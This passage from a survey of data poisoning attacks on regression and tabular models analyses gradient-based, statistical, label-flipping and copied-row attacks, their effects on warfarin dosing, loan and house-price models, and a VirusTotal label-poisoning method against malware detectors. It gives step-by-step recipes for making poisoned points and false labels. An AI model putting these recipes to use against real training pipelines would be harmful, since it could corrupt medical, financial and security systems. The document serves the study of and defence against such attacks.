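| (0.6, 0.44) | 0.56 (InvFlip) | $x$ and $y$ | (0.93, 1) | 0.00076 |

The most damaging position for two points is (0, 1). Copies that start on the left reach it if they begin at the boundary or can move there, but with a fixed InvFlip value they do less than a third of the damage. Copies that start on the right never reach it. As they move right, their leverage grows, but their residual shrinks because the clean line rises towards them. At $x$ = 0.93 the two effects balance, so the gradient is zero and the search stops with about a quarter of the possible damage. To do better,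 the points would first have to cross the middle of the data, where they do less harm, and the search only makes moves that increase the damage.

In a real dataset the attacker copies dozens of points, so presumably some start on the right side of each important input. That may be why the choice of starting inputs made so little difference.

### Results on health, loan and house data

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks on three public datasets. The models predicted patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots; the interest rates of loans made through Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform; and the sale prices of houses. The researchers turned categories, such as the purpose of a loan, into 0-or-1 inputs, after which the datasets had 167, 89 and 275 inputs, respectively.

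They took 1,400 records from each and split them equally into training, validation and test sets, which would leave about 467 clean training points. They raised the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% in steps of 4 percentage points, which means adding about 20 to 117 poisoned points, and averaged the results over five runs. The test points were always clean.

In the most extreme case, OptP raised the test MSE to 155.7 times that of the clean model. The paper doesn't say which model and dataset produced this number. For ridge regression on the house data, the factor was 60.22. Because the MSE squares the errors, the typical prediction error grew less, roughly 12-fold in the first case and 8-fold in the second.

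OptP's MSE was up to 6.83 times as high as the baseline attack's, with the largest ratio occurring for LASSO on the house data. The next table shows the test MSE at a 20% poisoning rate for the variants the paper lists for LASSO.

| Starting value | What moves | Objective | MSE, loan data | MSE, house data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvFlip | $x$ | training | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| BFlip | $x$ | training | 0.033 | 0.172 |
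| InvFlip | $x$ and $y$ | training | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| BFlip | $x$ and $y$ | training | 0.032 | 0.172 |
| InvFlip | $x$ and $y$ | validation | – | 0.369 |
| BFlip | $x$ and $y$ | validation | 0.0376 | – |

The first row is the baseline. (The paper's text says that the attack behind the factor of 6.83 started from BFlip, but its own tables say InvFlip.)

On the house data, starting the values at the boundary, 0 or 1, more than tripled the damage. Letting them move as well then added nothing, as expected if the gradient kept pushing them against the boundary. Letting the values move from an InvFlip start did not help either under the training objective, but switching that attack to the validation objective multiplied the MSE by seven. This is probably because a model with 275 inputs and fewer than 500 clean training points can fit those points closely and still predict badly for new houses,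 which makes training error a poor guide for the attacker.

The strongest attack on the house data had an MSE of 0.369 at poisoning rates of 12%, 16% and 20%, so the attacker gained nothing by raising the rate from 12% to 20%. This MSE corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 1. Jagielski and colleagues don't explain the plateau. The second-best attack's MSE rose from 0.08 to 0.172 over the same range.

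BFlip was the best starting point in five of the six combinations of dataset and model that the paper lists, and moving both $x$ and $y$ was also best in five of the six. Each of the two objectives was best in three. No single set of choices was best in all six, so an attacker would have to try several, which would take little time. On machines with 32 processor cores, an attack took 160 seconds on average for LASSO on the loan data, 337 seconds for ridge regression on the house data and 408 seconds for LASSO on the house data.

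The loan data was harder to poison. At a 20% poisoning rate, the best attack on LASSO produced an MSE only 39% higher than the baseline attack's. Jagielski and colleagues note that interest rates don't depend very linearly on the inputs, so the clean model's error is already high. They suggest that when clean data lie close to the fitted plane, poisoned points can be placed further from them and shift the model more, whereas loan records are already widely scattered.

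Two other things probably contributed. The same rise in error multiplies a high starting error by less. In the worked example, a rise of 0.00296 multiplies a clean MSE of 0.0001 by about 31, but a clean MSE of 0.01 by only 1.3. The loan data also had the fewest inputs for the same number of records, and fewer inputs give poisoned points less leverage. Jagielski and colleagues list the ratio of records to inputs among the things that determine which attack works best, but they did not vary it separately.

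To check whether OptP looked strong only because the adapted baseline was weak, Jagielski and colleagues repeated Xiao and colleagues' experiment on PDF files, some of them malicious, with 300 training files. The baseline did about as much damage as Xiao and colleagues had reported, and OptP did no better. This fits the explanation of OptP's lead elsewhere, because with only two possible labels InvFlip and BFlip are identical, and there is no continuous label to adjust.

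### How near OptP comes to the worst case

OptP's results are a lower bound on what an attacker with the same powers could achieve, because the search may miss points that do more harm. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) note in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that the bilevel problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Gradient methods find only local optima, like the one at (0.93, 1) in the worked example.

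Jagielski and colleagues' own results show that the bound can be loose. For LASSO on the loan data, their much simpler statistical attack, StatP, produced an MSE 11% higher than OptP did. They also computed OptP's points on a substitute dataset and added them to the real training set. On the loan and health data, these points did between 3% and 30% more damage than points computed on the real data, even though the attacker had less information. On the house data, they did 78% more damage against LASSO and 52% less against ridge regression. If the attacks computed on the real data had been close to the worst case, the substitute versions could not have done so much more damage.

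According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning attacks to date rely on this kind of transfer, using points that the attacker optimised against a stand-in model. In these experiments, keeping the training data secret would have given little protection against OptP, except for ridge regression on the house data.

In other respects the set-up favours the attacker, who controls both coordinates of every poisoned point. Nobody inspects the data, and the operator fits the model once, on a small training set containing exactly the share of poisoned points the attacker planned. The lowest poisoning rate was 4%, so the experiments don't directly measure the effect of 1%. But they show that a plain regression model with no defence can fail badly at rates that Jagielski and colleagues consider realistic.

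### A change of objective: Nopt

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, kept the loop and the gradient and changed only what the attacker maximises. Their attack, Nopt, uses

$$E=\left|\frac{L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p)}{L(D_{\text{tr}})}-\frac{n+p}{n}\right|$$

where $L$ is now a sum of squared errors and not an average. If the added points were distributed like the clean ones, the loss would grow in proportion to the number of points, and $E$ would be zero. The further the added points lie from the line, the larger $E$ becomes. Unlike the 2018 objectives, this one counts the errors on the poisoned points themselves.

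Wen and colleagues tested Nopt on the same three kinds of data and on bicycle rentals, with four types of linear regression. At a 20% poisoning rate, they report a higher MSE for Nopt than for the 2018 attack in all 16 combinations. They put the improvement at a factor of 1.2 on the drug data, 1.3 on the house data, 1.5 on the loan data and 4.0 on the bicycle data.

These factors may overstate the harm to anyone who uses the model. The paper describes Nopt as affecting the MSE "on the training data set", and it is unclear whether the error was measured on clean test points. If the measurement includes the poisoned points, Nopt has an advantage because it maximises that same error. In the worked example, two poisoned points at (0.5, 0) shift every prediction by only 0.008, but each ends up 0.392 below the line, and together they account for about 98% of the rise in squared error over the whole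 training set. An attacker who aimed for a high $E$ could settle for points like these, which hardly change any prediction.

Two of the results tables also contradict each other. For the 2018 attack on the house data, one table gives MSEs of 0.055, 0.07 and 0.085 for three types of regression at a 20% poisoning rate. The other gives the same three numbers for LASSO alone at rates of 4%, 12% and 20%. The numbers for the other datasets and for Nopt reappear in the same way. The size of Nopt's advantage is therefore uncertain even within these experiments.

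### Neural networks

The gradient through the fit relies on two properties of linear models that neural networks lack. Training reaches a point where the gradient is exactly zero, and the matrix $A$ is small. Operators usually stop training a network before it reaches such a point. The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, and for a network it contains the second derivatives of the loss. A linear model with 88 inputs has 89 parameters. Even a tiny network with the same inputs and two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units has 3,121, so its matrix has nearly ten million entries.

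Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues used for poisoning in 2017, avoids the matrix by differentiating through the training run instead of the finished fit. Training is a sequence of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step depends on the poisoned points, because they are part of $L$. The attacker runs $T$ steps forwards, computes the error $W$ on clean data at the end, and then goes through the steps in reverse. Let $v$ stand for the effect of a small change in the current parameters on the final error, and $G$ for the gradient that the attacker wants. At the end of training, $v$ is the derivative of $W$ with respect to the final parameters, and $G$ is zero. For each step back, the attacker updates

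$$G\leftarrow G-\eta\,\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta L\right)^{\top}v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\eta\,\left(\nabla^2_\theta L\right)v$$

using the old $v$ in both. The first update adds the poisoned point's influence through that one training step, and the second carries $v$ back to the step before. The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta L$ appears only multiplied by a vector, and software can compute that product without ever writing out the matrix.

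The training run doesn't need to be long. Suppose the model is just the average of 100 numbers, and training approaches it from 0 with a step size of 0.1. Raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the exact average by 0.01. After 30 steps, the reverse pass gives 0.0096, so stopping early makes the gradient 4% too small.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used this method in what they believe is the first study of optimal availability attacks on neural networks for regression, as earlier work had concentrated on linear models. They trained networks with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units on the loan data (3,361 training points) and on heart disease records (1,599 points). They raised the poisoning rate from 0% to 45% in seven stages and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. To save time, they optimised the poisoned points in batches (252 points each for the loan data) and froze each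 batch before starting the next.

The poisoned networks had larger test errors than linear models under the same kind of attack, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that networks may be more vulnerable. They present these results only as graphs, for two datasets and very small networks. The attacker again knew the training data, the model and its loss function, and the training run simulated in the attack had as many steps as the victim's. Poisoned points replaced clean ones, so at the highest poisoning rate the models also lost 45% of their clean data. A network has far more parameters to estimate, so this loss could be expected to harm it more than a linear model, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing clean data from the effect of the poisoned points.

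The attack also has a weight that balances doing damage against keeping the poisoned points close to the clean data to evade defences such as TRIM. With no defence in place, shifting the weight towards concealment reduced the damage to both linear models and neural networks.

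## Experiments with statistical poisoning that needs little knowledge

If the most harmful points lie near the corners of the permitted range, as OptP's results suggest, an attacker can put points there and skip the search. Jagielski and colleagues built their statistical attack, StatP, on this idea.

### How StatP makes a point

StatP creates each poisoned point in four steps:

1. Draw a random input from a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several variables at once) with the mean and covariance of the training data.
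2. Round each coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
3. Submit the rounded input to the model and note the prediction.
4. Record the opposite extreme as the response: 0 if the prediction is above 0.5, and 1 if it is below.

The covariance measures which variables rise and fall together, so points drawn using it tend to pair large floor areas with high room counts, as in real houses. Rounding then gives the point leverage. The attacker queries the model to find which extreme response is further from its prediction. In the worked example, the clean line predicts 0.6 at $x$ = 1, so StatP records a 0. An attacker who guessed 1 instead would make the line steeper and partly cancel the effect of the other poisoned points.

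The inputs in that example have a mean of 0.5, so StatP places about half of its points at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). Adding one of each to the 98 clean points changes the slope from 0.40 to −0.07.

StatP's random draws have the same mean and covariance as the training data, but the rounded points do not, although Jagielski and colleagues describe the poisoned points this way. In the worked example, rounding raises the standard deviation of the inputs from 0.1 to 0.5. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that defences rejecting extreme values can detect these points. Rounding can also produce impossible records. If a dataset stores the purpose of a loan as a row of 0-or-1 inputs, one for each purpose, a StatP point may have two purposes or none, and an online form with a drop-down menu would not accept it.

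The attacker must know the input variables and their ranges, have a rough estimate of the mean and covariance, and be able to query the model once for each point. They don't need the training records, the fitted parameters or the type of regression. A system already in use may be easy to query because it routinely gives predictions. For example, a would-be borrower can ask for a quote.

### StatP against OptP

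StatP usually does less damage than OptP. Its 11% lead for LASSO on the loan data was an exception, and the two were about level for ridge regression on the health and loan data. In the separate experiment on PDF files, StatP beat OptP by 40% for ridge regression. (The paper is inconsistent about whether StatP also beats the baseline attack. The text says that the baseline is generally stronger, but the captions to the graphs say the reverse.)

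StatP can do more damage than a gradient-based attack, even though it uses less information. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that, for ridge regression, the most harmful positions are in the corners, where StatP always puts its points. A gradient search can stop short of the corners. In the worked example, one ended at (0.93, 1) and raised the MSE by only 0.00076. Two StatP points raise it by 0.0017 in the least damaging draw and by 0.0023 on average, against a maximum of 0.0030.

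StatP generated its points in about a tenth of a second for the house data and a hundredth of a second for the loan data, while OptP took minutes. The time saved probably matters little in practice, since most attackers can wait that long. StatP's more useful advantage is that it needs less information than OptP.

### Points made from other people's data

Jagielski and colleagues ran their transfer test on both StatP and OptP, using poisoning points made from substitute data. The table shows the MSE after the transferred attack divided by the MSE after the same attack made with the real data, averaged over five runs.

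| Data | OptP, LASSO | OptP, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1.092 | 1.301 | 0.971 | 0.927 |
| Loans | 1.028 | 1.100 | 1.110 | 0.989 |
| Houses | 1.779 | 0.479 | 1.034 | 0.886 |

A ratio of 1 means that the attacker lost nothing by using substitute data. Below 1, the transferred attack did less damage than the original, and above 1 it did more. (The paper's text says that transferred OptP attacks on LASSO had MSEs 3% lower than the originals. All three LASSO ratios for OptP are above 1, so this is probably a misreading of 1.028.)

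The ratios compare two poisoned models, so a low ratio does not mean the model was safe. The lowest, 0.479, is for OptP against ridge regression on the house data. In that case, the original attack raised the MSE to about 60 times that of the clean model. If the ratio holds at the same poisoning rate, the transferred attack still raised the MSE to about 29 times that of the clean model.

StatP's ratios all lie between 0.886 and 1.110, a much narrower range than OptP's. This is probably because StatP uses only the data's mean and covariance, and rounding removes most small errors in them, so draws of 0.31 and 0.35 both become 0. OptP, by contrast, adjusts every point to suit particular records. The house data has many inputs for its few records, so models fitted to different samples of houses can differ a lot. That may explain both outliers, though Jagielski and colleagues leave the explanation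 to future work.

The substitute records presumably came from the same dataset as the real ones. An attacker with records from another hospital, or from five years earlier, might be less successful.

### Why StatP fails on nonlinear models

All of these targets were linear. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) also tested StatP on a neural network, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, which can fit curves. StatP barely affected them. With 10% poison, the neural network's MSE rose from 0.051 to 0.055.

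Their explanation is that StatP's points do not contradict the real data. Real records seldom have all their inputs at the extremes, so the corners of the input range are almost empty. A straight line has one slope for the whole range, so a false value in a corner tilts it everywhere. A curve can bend to meet the false value and stay where it was among the real records.

The table compares two models' predictions at $x$ = 0.3, near the lower end of the real data. The first model is the line from the worked example. The second predicts a weighted average of nearby records, where the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The clean inputs are assumed to be normally distributed.

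| Model | No poisoned points | Two at (0, 1) | Two at (0.3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.320 | 0.437 | 0.383 |
| Local average | 0.360 | 0.361 | 0.407 |

Poisoned points in the corner do the most harm to the fitted line but almost none to the local average, while poisoned points among the real records shift both.

Nonlinear models are vulnerable to some poisoning attacks. A gradient-based attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did more damage to small neural networks than to linear models. To poison a flexible model without gradients, an attacker has to add samples that pair false target values with inputs similar to the real ones.

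### Flip

Müller and colleagues designed a poisoning attack called Flip. The attacker knows nothing about the model, not even its type, and cannot query it. The attacker has a substitute dataset from the same field, smaller than the real training set, and knows the range of believable responses. The attacker can add records but cannot change anyone else's.

For each substitute record, Flip measures the distance from the response to the farther end of the response range. It keeps the records with the largest distances, as many as the attacker can add, and moves their responses to that end, leaving the inputs unchanged. Suppose four records have responses of 0.05, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker can add two. The distances are 0.95, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, so Flip picks the first and last records and changes their responses to 1 and 0.

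(The printed algorithm decides which way to move a response by comparing it with half the width of the range, when it should use the midpoint. The two are equal for a range that starts at 0, as in the experiments. For a range of 10 to 14, the printed rule would send every response to 10, including any that were already there.)

Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets with 2 to 248 inputs, including the three that Jagielski and colleagues used. They gave the attacker 25% of each dataset as substitute data, trained on 60% and tested on 15%. The targets were four linear models and the three nonlinear ones, and the operator tuned each model's settings on the poisoned data. The amount of poison ranged from 0% to 10%, apparently as a share of the clean training points. If so, 4% poison is a poisoning rate of 3.8%.

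With 4% poison, the MSE of most models doubled on average across the datasets, and it kept rising roughly linearly as more poison was added. Most of the clean models had an MSE of around 0.003, or a typical error of about 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, so doubling the MSE raises the typical error to about 0.077. This is much milder than OptP's worst results, but this attacker had no access to the model.

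Support vector regression and Huber regression were much more resistant. Huber regression is a linear method that squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Both models limit the influence of a point with an extreme response. Flip's points have ordinary inputs, so they lack the leverage to overcome this limit.

Müller and colleagues report that Flip did more damage than StatP on all the datasets. But they averaged this comparison over all seven models, including three that StatP hardly affects, so it doesn't show that Flip is the stronger attack on linear models. In the table above, the corner points moved the line almost twice as far as the points among the real records did.

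### One copied row

Flip spreads false responses over many records to make predictions worse in general. An attacker who wants to change one prediction can instead put the false label where it most affects that prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested the simplest form of this integrity attack. The attacker copies the row whose prediction they want to change, gives the copy the wrong label and adds it to the data. This requires no knowledge of the model and no optimisation.

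The main targets were TabPFN and TabICL, two tabular foundation models. These are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. They receive labelled rows along with each new case and predict its label without further training, so a poisoned row takes effect as soon as it enters the model's input. Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. The experiment covered 30 two-class datasets, and the table shows how often one poisoned row reversed a correct prediction.

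| Model | Correct predictions reversed by one poisoned row |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| TabPFN | 65% |
| TabICL | 53% |
| CatBoost | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

The datasets supplied between 432 and 2,400 labelled rows, so one poisoned row made up 0.04% to 0.23% of them. Three poisoned rows flipped almost all targeted predictions in TabPFN and TabICL but hardly changed the models' performance on other cases. As a control, Alparslan repeated the experiment with correctly labelled copies. These flipped only one prediction across all models, datasets and numbers of copies, so the wrong label caused the damage.

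The range from 98.7% to 1.8% fits the explanation of StatP's failure. Flexible models can be unaffected by false values in a region with no real cases, but they are the most exposed to a false value at the exact position of a real case. A random forest combines many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows, and any given row ends up in about 63% of the samples. Standard forests keep splitting the data until each final group has a single label, so a tree trained on the poisoned copy will almost always predict the copy's label for an identical case, which is usually enough for a majority. CatBoost also combines trees, but each one makes only a small correction to those before it. Logistic regression fits a single set of weights to all the rows, and one row with ordinary inputs barely changes them.

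The attacker has to know every input of the target case in advance, which is plausible if the attacker will submit the case, as a loan applicant or malware writer would. Alparslan chose exact copies because they should show the effect most clearly, but points out that they are also the easiest to find, because the operator can check for duplicates before each prediction. In the two foundation models, a genuine duplicate with the right label also gave good protection, and a single poisoned copy never overcame it. The set-up favoured the attacker in one way, by letting them overwrite existing rows.

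### Control over labels

Wrong labels do much less harm when the attacker doesn't aim them. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) relabelled malicious network traffic as harmless in 2,000 example rows and measured accuracy on 1,000 other cases. On one of their two datasets, with 10% of the labels flipped, TabPFN was still 99.6% accurate and TabICL 99.2%. At 20%, TabPFN fell only to 98.9%, but TabICL dropped to 88.2% and varied widely between runs. Half of the rows were malicious. If the 20% refers to all rows, as it does in the same paper's backdoor test, 40% of the malicious rows had the wrong label, so correct labels still outnumbered false ones. (The paper also reports that XGBoost, a conventional tree-based model, was unaffected by the flipped labels, but it was trained on clean data for this test.)

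Nassiri and colleagues then tested an attacker who could not change labels and could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include. The attacker filled up to 20% of the places with the rows closest to the opposite class. Accuracy hardly changed for any model, including XGBoost, which this time trained on the chosen rows. At 20%, TabPFN's accuracy on the same dataset was 99.6%, against 99.8% with randomly selected rows. This is weak evidence that correct labels give protection, because the experiment covered one selection rule on two easy datasets and the attacker could not alter inputs.

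Every low-knowledge attack here that did serious damage used false responses or labels. Keeping the model and its training data secret would not have stopped StatP, Flip or the copied row, but an independent source of labels could have. Independent labels would not help if the correct label suits the attacker, as it did in Nelson and colleagues' attack on the spam filter.

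## Experiments on drug dosing, lending and other high-stakes predictions

An MSE on a scale from 0 to 1 gives little idea of how a poisoned model would affect a patient or a borrower. Jagielski et al. and Müller et al. therefore each calculated how their attacks would change people's doses of warfarin, the anticoagulant covered by one of their datasets.

### The warfarin task

Warfarin is one of the leading causes of drug-related adverse events in the United States, according to *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014). Too little may fail to prevent a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can be ten times as high for one patient as for another. Doctors judge the dose by the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how long blood takes to clot. The INR is about 1 without the drug, and most patients on warfarin need one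 between 2 and 3. Patients usually start on a fixed dose, which the doctor adjusts over many clinic visits in the first weeks or months.

Variants of two genes, together with age and height, account for about half of the differences in patients' warfarin doses. Researchers have built formulas that predict a patient's dose from such information. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* explains that these formulas are linear regressions that help doctors choose the initial dose. Fredrikson and colleagues note that linear regression did at least as well as many more complex methods. A linear model is therefore a realistic target for poisoning experiments as well as a convenient one.

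Both poisoning studies used records from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which pooled data on about 5,700 patients. The models predict the stable dose, the one that kept a patient's INR on target. Müller and colleagues count 59 contributors, who each supplied an average of 1.7% of the dataset. They suggest several reasons a contributor might falsify records, including a personal grudge, a wish to damage a rival company's reputation and a bet on a falling share price.

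The number 59 may refer to individuals. According to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, the consortium included 22 research groups from 11 countries, while Fredrikson and colleagues report 21 sites in 9 countries. If there were 22 groups, each contributed about 4.5% of the data on average. One dishonest group of average size could supply more than the 2% poisoning rate that Müller and colleagues tested. An 8% rate would take nearly two such groups, and a 20% rate more than four.

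### Dose changes at a 20% poisoning rate

Jagielski and colleagues poisoned the dosing models with OptP, their gradient-based attack. They reported quantiles of the change in patients' predicted doses. Half of the patients had a change at least as large as the 0.5 quantile, or median, and a tenth had a change at least as large as the 0.9 quantile.

The last column of the table is a calculation for comparison, not a result from the paper. It assumes that the poisoned model gives everyone the same dose, 72 mg a week.

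| Share of patients | Ridge: dose changed by at least | LASSO: dose changed by at least | If everyone got 72 mg a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.5% | 37.2% | 37% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 73% |
| 50% | 151.0% | 139.3% | 140% |
| 25% | 274.2% | 224.1% | 243% |
| 10% | 459.6% | 358.9% | 365% |

The paper describes some of these figures wrongly. Its introduction says that the doses of 75% of patients changed "by an average of 93.49%", and a later summary also calls 139.31% an average. Both are minimums for the patients concerned, so the average changes must have been larger. The text also calls 359% a maximum, but it is the minimum change for the most affected tenth of patients under LASSO. The same minimum under ridge regression is 460%.

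A predicted dose cannot fall by more than 100% unless the model predicts a negative dose, which a linear model can do. If it predicted none, the changes above 100% were all increases, and the predicted dose for at least half of the patients rose to about 2.4 times its original value or more.

The LASSO results are close to the last column, except in the 75% row. The attack may therefore have pushed most predictions up to a similar high level, though other patterns could produce the same quantiles. If so, the patients who need the least warfarin have the largest percentage changes. Raising a weekly dose to 72 mg is a 365% increase for a patient on 15.5 mg, but a 37% increase for a patient on 52.5 mg.

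It is also unclear what Jagielski and colleagues compared the poisoned doses with. The initial doses look like the ones patients really took, although the paper describes them as the clean models' predictions. It lists a single set for both ridge and LASSO, and several values convert to round daily doses, such as 21 and 52.5 mg a week (exactly 3 and 7.5 mg a day). If these are the real doses, the reported changes include errors that the clean models would have made anyway. Those errors are probably too small to explain a median change of 139%, but they could account for much of the smallest changes.

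### How the 8% result was retold

Jagielski and colleagues also report that at a lower poisoning rate of 8%, the change in dosage was 75.06% "for half of patients". They don't say which model this refers to. If this figure is read like the other quantiles, half of the patients had their predicted dose changed by at least 75%.

A later survey of machine-learning deployment described this result as an "incorrect dosage for half of the patients". That description omits the main finding, which was the size of the median change. Half of patients always lie at or above the median, whatever the attack does. The description probably also understates how many patients were affected. If half of the doses changed by 75% or more, the share that changed by more than, say, 20% must be at least half and is likely to be well above it.

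Jagielski and colleagues compared predicted doses on a computer, and no patient received any of them, although the phrase "incorrect dosage" also suggests that somebody took the wrong dose.

### Acceptable doses at a 2% poisoning rate

Müller and colleagues used a much weaker attacker. They added 2% poisoned points made with Flip, which needs only substitute records and gives them false extreme doses. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true stable dose, presumably in milligrams a week. They also counted acceptable doses, those predicted within 20% of the true dose.

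| Model | Error, clean data | Error, 2% poison | Change in number of acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | +1.1% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | −21.1% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | −22.3% |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | −22.3% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | −21.3% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | −11.4% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | −14.1% |

The median of the seven errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the median loss of acceptable doses was 21%. Huber regression was almost unaffected and was also the most accurate model on clean data, so in this experiment choosing it for its resistance to poisoning would not have reduced accuracy. Support vector regression had resisted poisoning well on average across Müller and colleagues' 26 datasets, but here its error rose by 15%.

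The 21% is a share of the patients whose doses were acceptable before the attack, not of all patients. Müller and colleagues don't report how many patients that was. If the clean model gave acceptable doses to 40 of every 100 patients, the poisoned model would give them to about 32.

Many predictions were unacceptable even before poisoning. For a patient who needs 30 mg a week, 20% is 6 mg, which is less than the clean models' average error. This is another reason to be wary of the phrase "incorrect dosage", because even an unpoisoned model often gets the dose wrong by this standard. It is more useful to measure how many more errors the attack causes.

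Flip may also do the most harm to patients who need low doses. It picks the records whose doses it can change the most. If the highest dose in the data is far above the typical one, most of those records will belong to patients on very little warfarin, and Flip will assign them the highest dose. A model trained on these records would predict doses that are too high for similar patients.

### Why the two results differ so much

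| | Jagielski and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 8% and 20% | 2% |
| Attacker knows | Training data and model | Substitute records |
| Clean training records | About 467 | About 3,300 |
| Measure | Change in predicted dose | Error against the true dose |
| Result for LASSO | Half of doses changed by at least 139% (at 20%) | Average error up 32%, acceptable doses down 22% |

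(The number of training records for Müller and colleagues assumes that they split the warfarin data in the same way as in their main experiments.)

Jagielski and colleagues' attacker had the advantage of a higher poisoning rate and a stronger attack. The small training set probably helped too, because a poisoned point can have a lot of leverage when there are 167 inputs and fewer than 500 clean records. Both papers tested several poisoning rates, but neither compared OptP with Flip or varied the number of clean records, so the two results don't show how much each difference contributed.

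The measures also differ in kind, because a large change in a prediction is not always a large error. If a patient needs 40 mg and the clean model predicts 30 mg, an attack that raises the prediction to 40 mg changes it by 33% but makes it correct. Müller and colleagues compare predictions with the true dose, which is closer to what matters for the patient.

Their experiment is also the more worrying of the two for anyone who runs such a system, even though its effect was smaller. If a model more than doubled half of its doses, a pharmacist would probably catch it at the first check. A rise in the average error from 8.5 mg to 11 mg would be much harder to notice, and causing it took only about as much data as an average contributor supplied.

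The poisoned records might reveal an OptP attack. OptP can give 0-or-1 inputs any value in between, so a poisoned "patient" could have 0.4 of one gene variant and 0.7 of another. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) describes a 2025 attack on ridge regression by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues that treats categories as either-or choices. This makes the optimisation much harder, and Guedes-Ayala and colleagues could find the worst possible attack only for toy examples. They used a faster approximate method for the rest. Flip avoids in-between values because it copies the inputs of real patients.

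### Loan rates and house prices

Jagielski and colleagues report their loan and house results on a 0-to-1 scale, not in percentage points or dollars. The paper doesn't give the scale's original limits, so the results can't be converted exactly. However, the square root of the MSE gives the typical error as a share of the range between the lowest and highest values.

Under the best attack on the loan data, LASSO's typical error was 17% of the range of interest rates at a 12% poisoning rate and 19% at a 20% rate. If interest rates ran from 5% to 29%, predictions would typically be off by 4.2 percentage points at the lower poisoning rate and 4.7 at the higher one. On a $10,000 balance, an error of 4.7 points is about $470 a year in interest. Part of this error was not due to the attack, because the clean model also fitted the loan data badly.

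The house result is far more extreme. If prices ran from $50,000 to $750,000, LASSO's typical error, 61% of the range, would be about $425,000, more than the price of many of the houses. The attack works as sabotage, but estate agents would almost certainly notice the errors and soon stop using the model.

The loan experiment also gives the attacker a power that a borrower would rarely have. The value to predict is the interest rate, which the lender normally sets. A borrower could lie about their income but could not write a false rate into the lender's records. (The model is not a realistic pricing tool either. Its inputs include the amount of principal that the borrower has paid off, which nobody knows when the loan is made.)

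A borrower is more likely to want one particular decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of an applicant who changes training labels so that the retrained model approves his loan. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes attackers who flip the labels recording whether selected past borrowers defaulted, so that a credit-scoring model approves risky loans or rejects good customers. Both attacks require access to the labels, which usually come from the lender's repayment records. A corrupt employee or an intruder therefore seems a more plausible attacker than an ordinary applicant.

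### Malware detectors and borrowed labels

An independent source of labels could have stopped StatP, Flip and the copied row, but an attacker can corrupt such a source too. Many developers of machine-learning malware detectors take their labels from VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with more than 70 commercial anti-virus engines. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) made those engines produce false labels.

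Their method works in four steps:

1. Take a harmless Android app and add a small file that anti-virus engines recognise as malicious. One of the files they selected was an image of only 55 bytes, which 32 of 62 engines flagged.
2. Put the file in the folder where apps keep images and layouts. The harmful file never runs, so the app still behaves as before.
3. Submit the app to VirusTotal, where on average 20 engines label it as malware.
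4. Wait for developers to download the app and its label as training data.

The trick works because the engines scan every file in the app, while the three feature extractors that Lan and colleagues tested ignore that folder. These extractors turn an app into inputs for a model, so the model is trained on the features of an ordinary harmless app with the label "malware".

Lan and colleagues tested poisoning on about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. Poisoning 1% of the training set lowered the detectors' performance by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. Detectors need such settings in practice because users soon abandon one that keeps flagging harmless apps.

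An integrity attack needed far less poisoned data. By changing 0.015% of the training data, about 6 apps in 40,000, the attacker could make a detector flag one chosen harmless app, such as a competitor's. In some configurations, 5 apps were enough. The attacker cloned the target app and got the engines to label the clones as malware. The attacker also added program instructions that never run, which shifted the clones' inputs slightly so that together they surrounded the target. This is similar to the copied-row attack on tabular models, except that the attacker doesn't have to write the label.

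These results are stronger evidence about real systems than the dosing studies in one respect, because the false labels came from commercial anti-virus engines. But the poisoned detectors were research models that Lan and colleagues trained themselves, and the attack corrupts only models that learn from the engines' labels, not the engines themselves.

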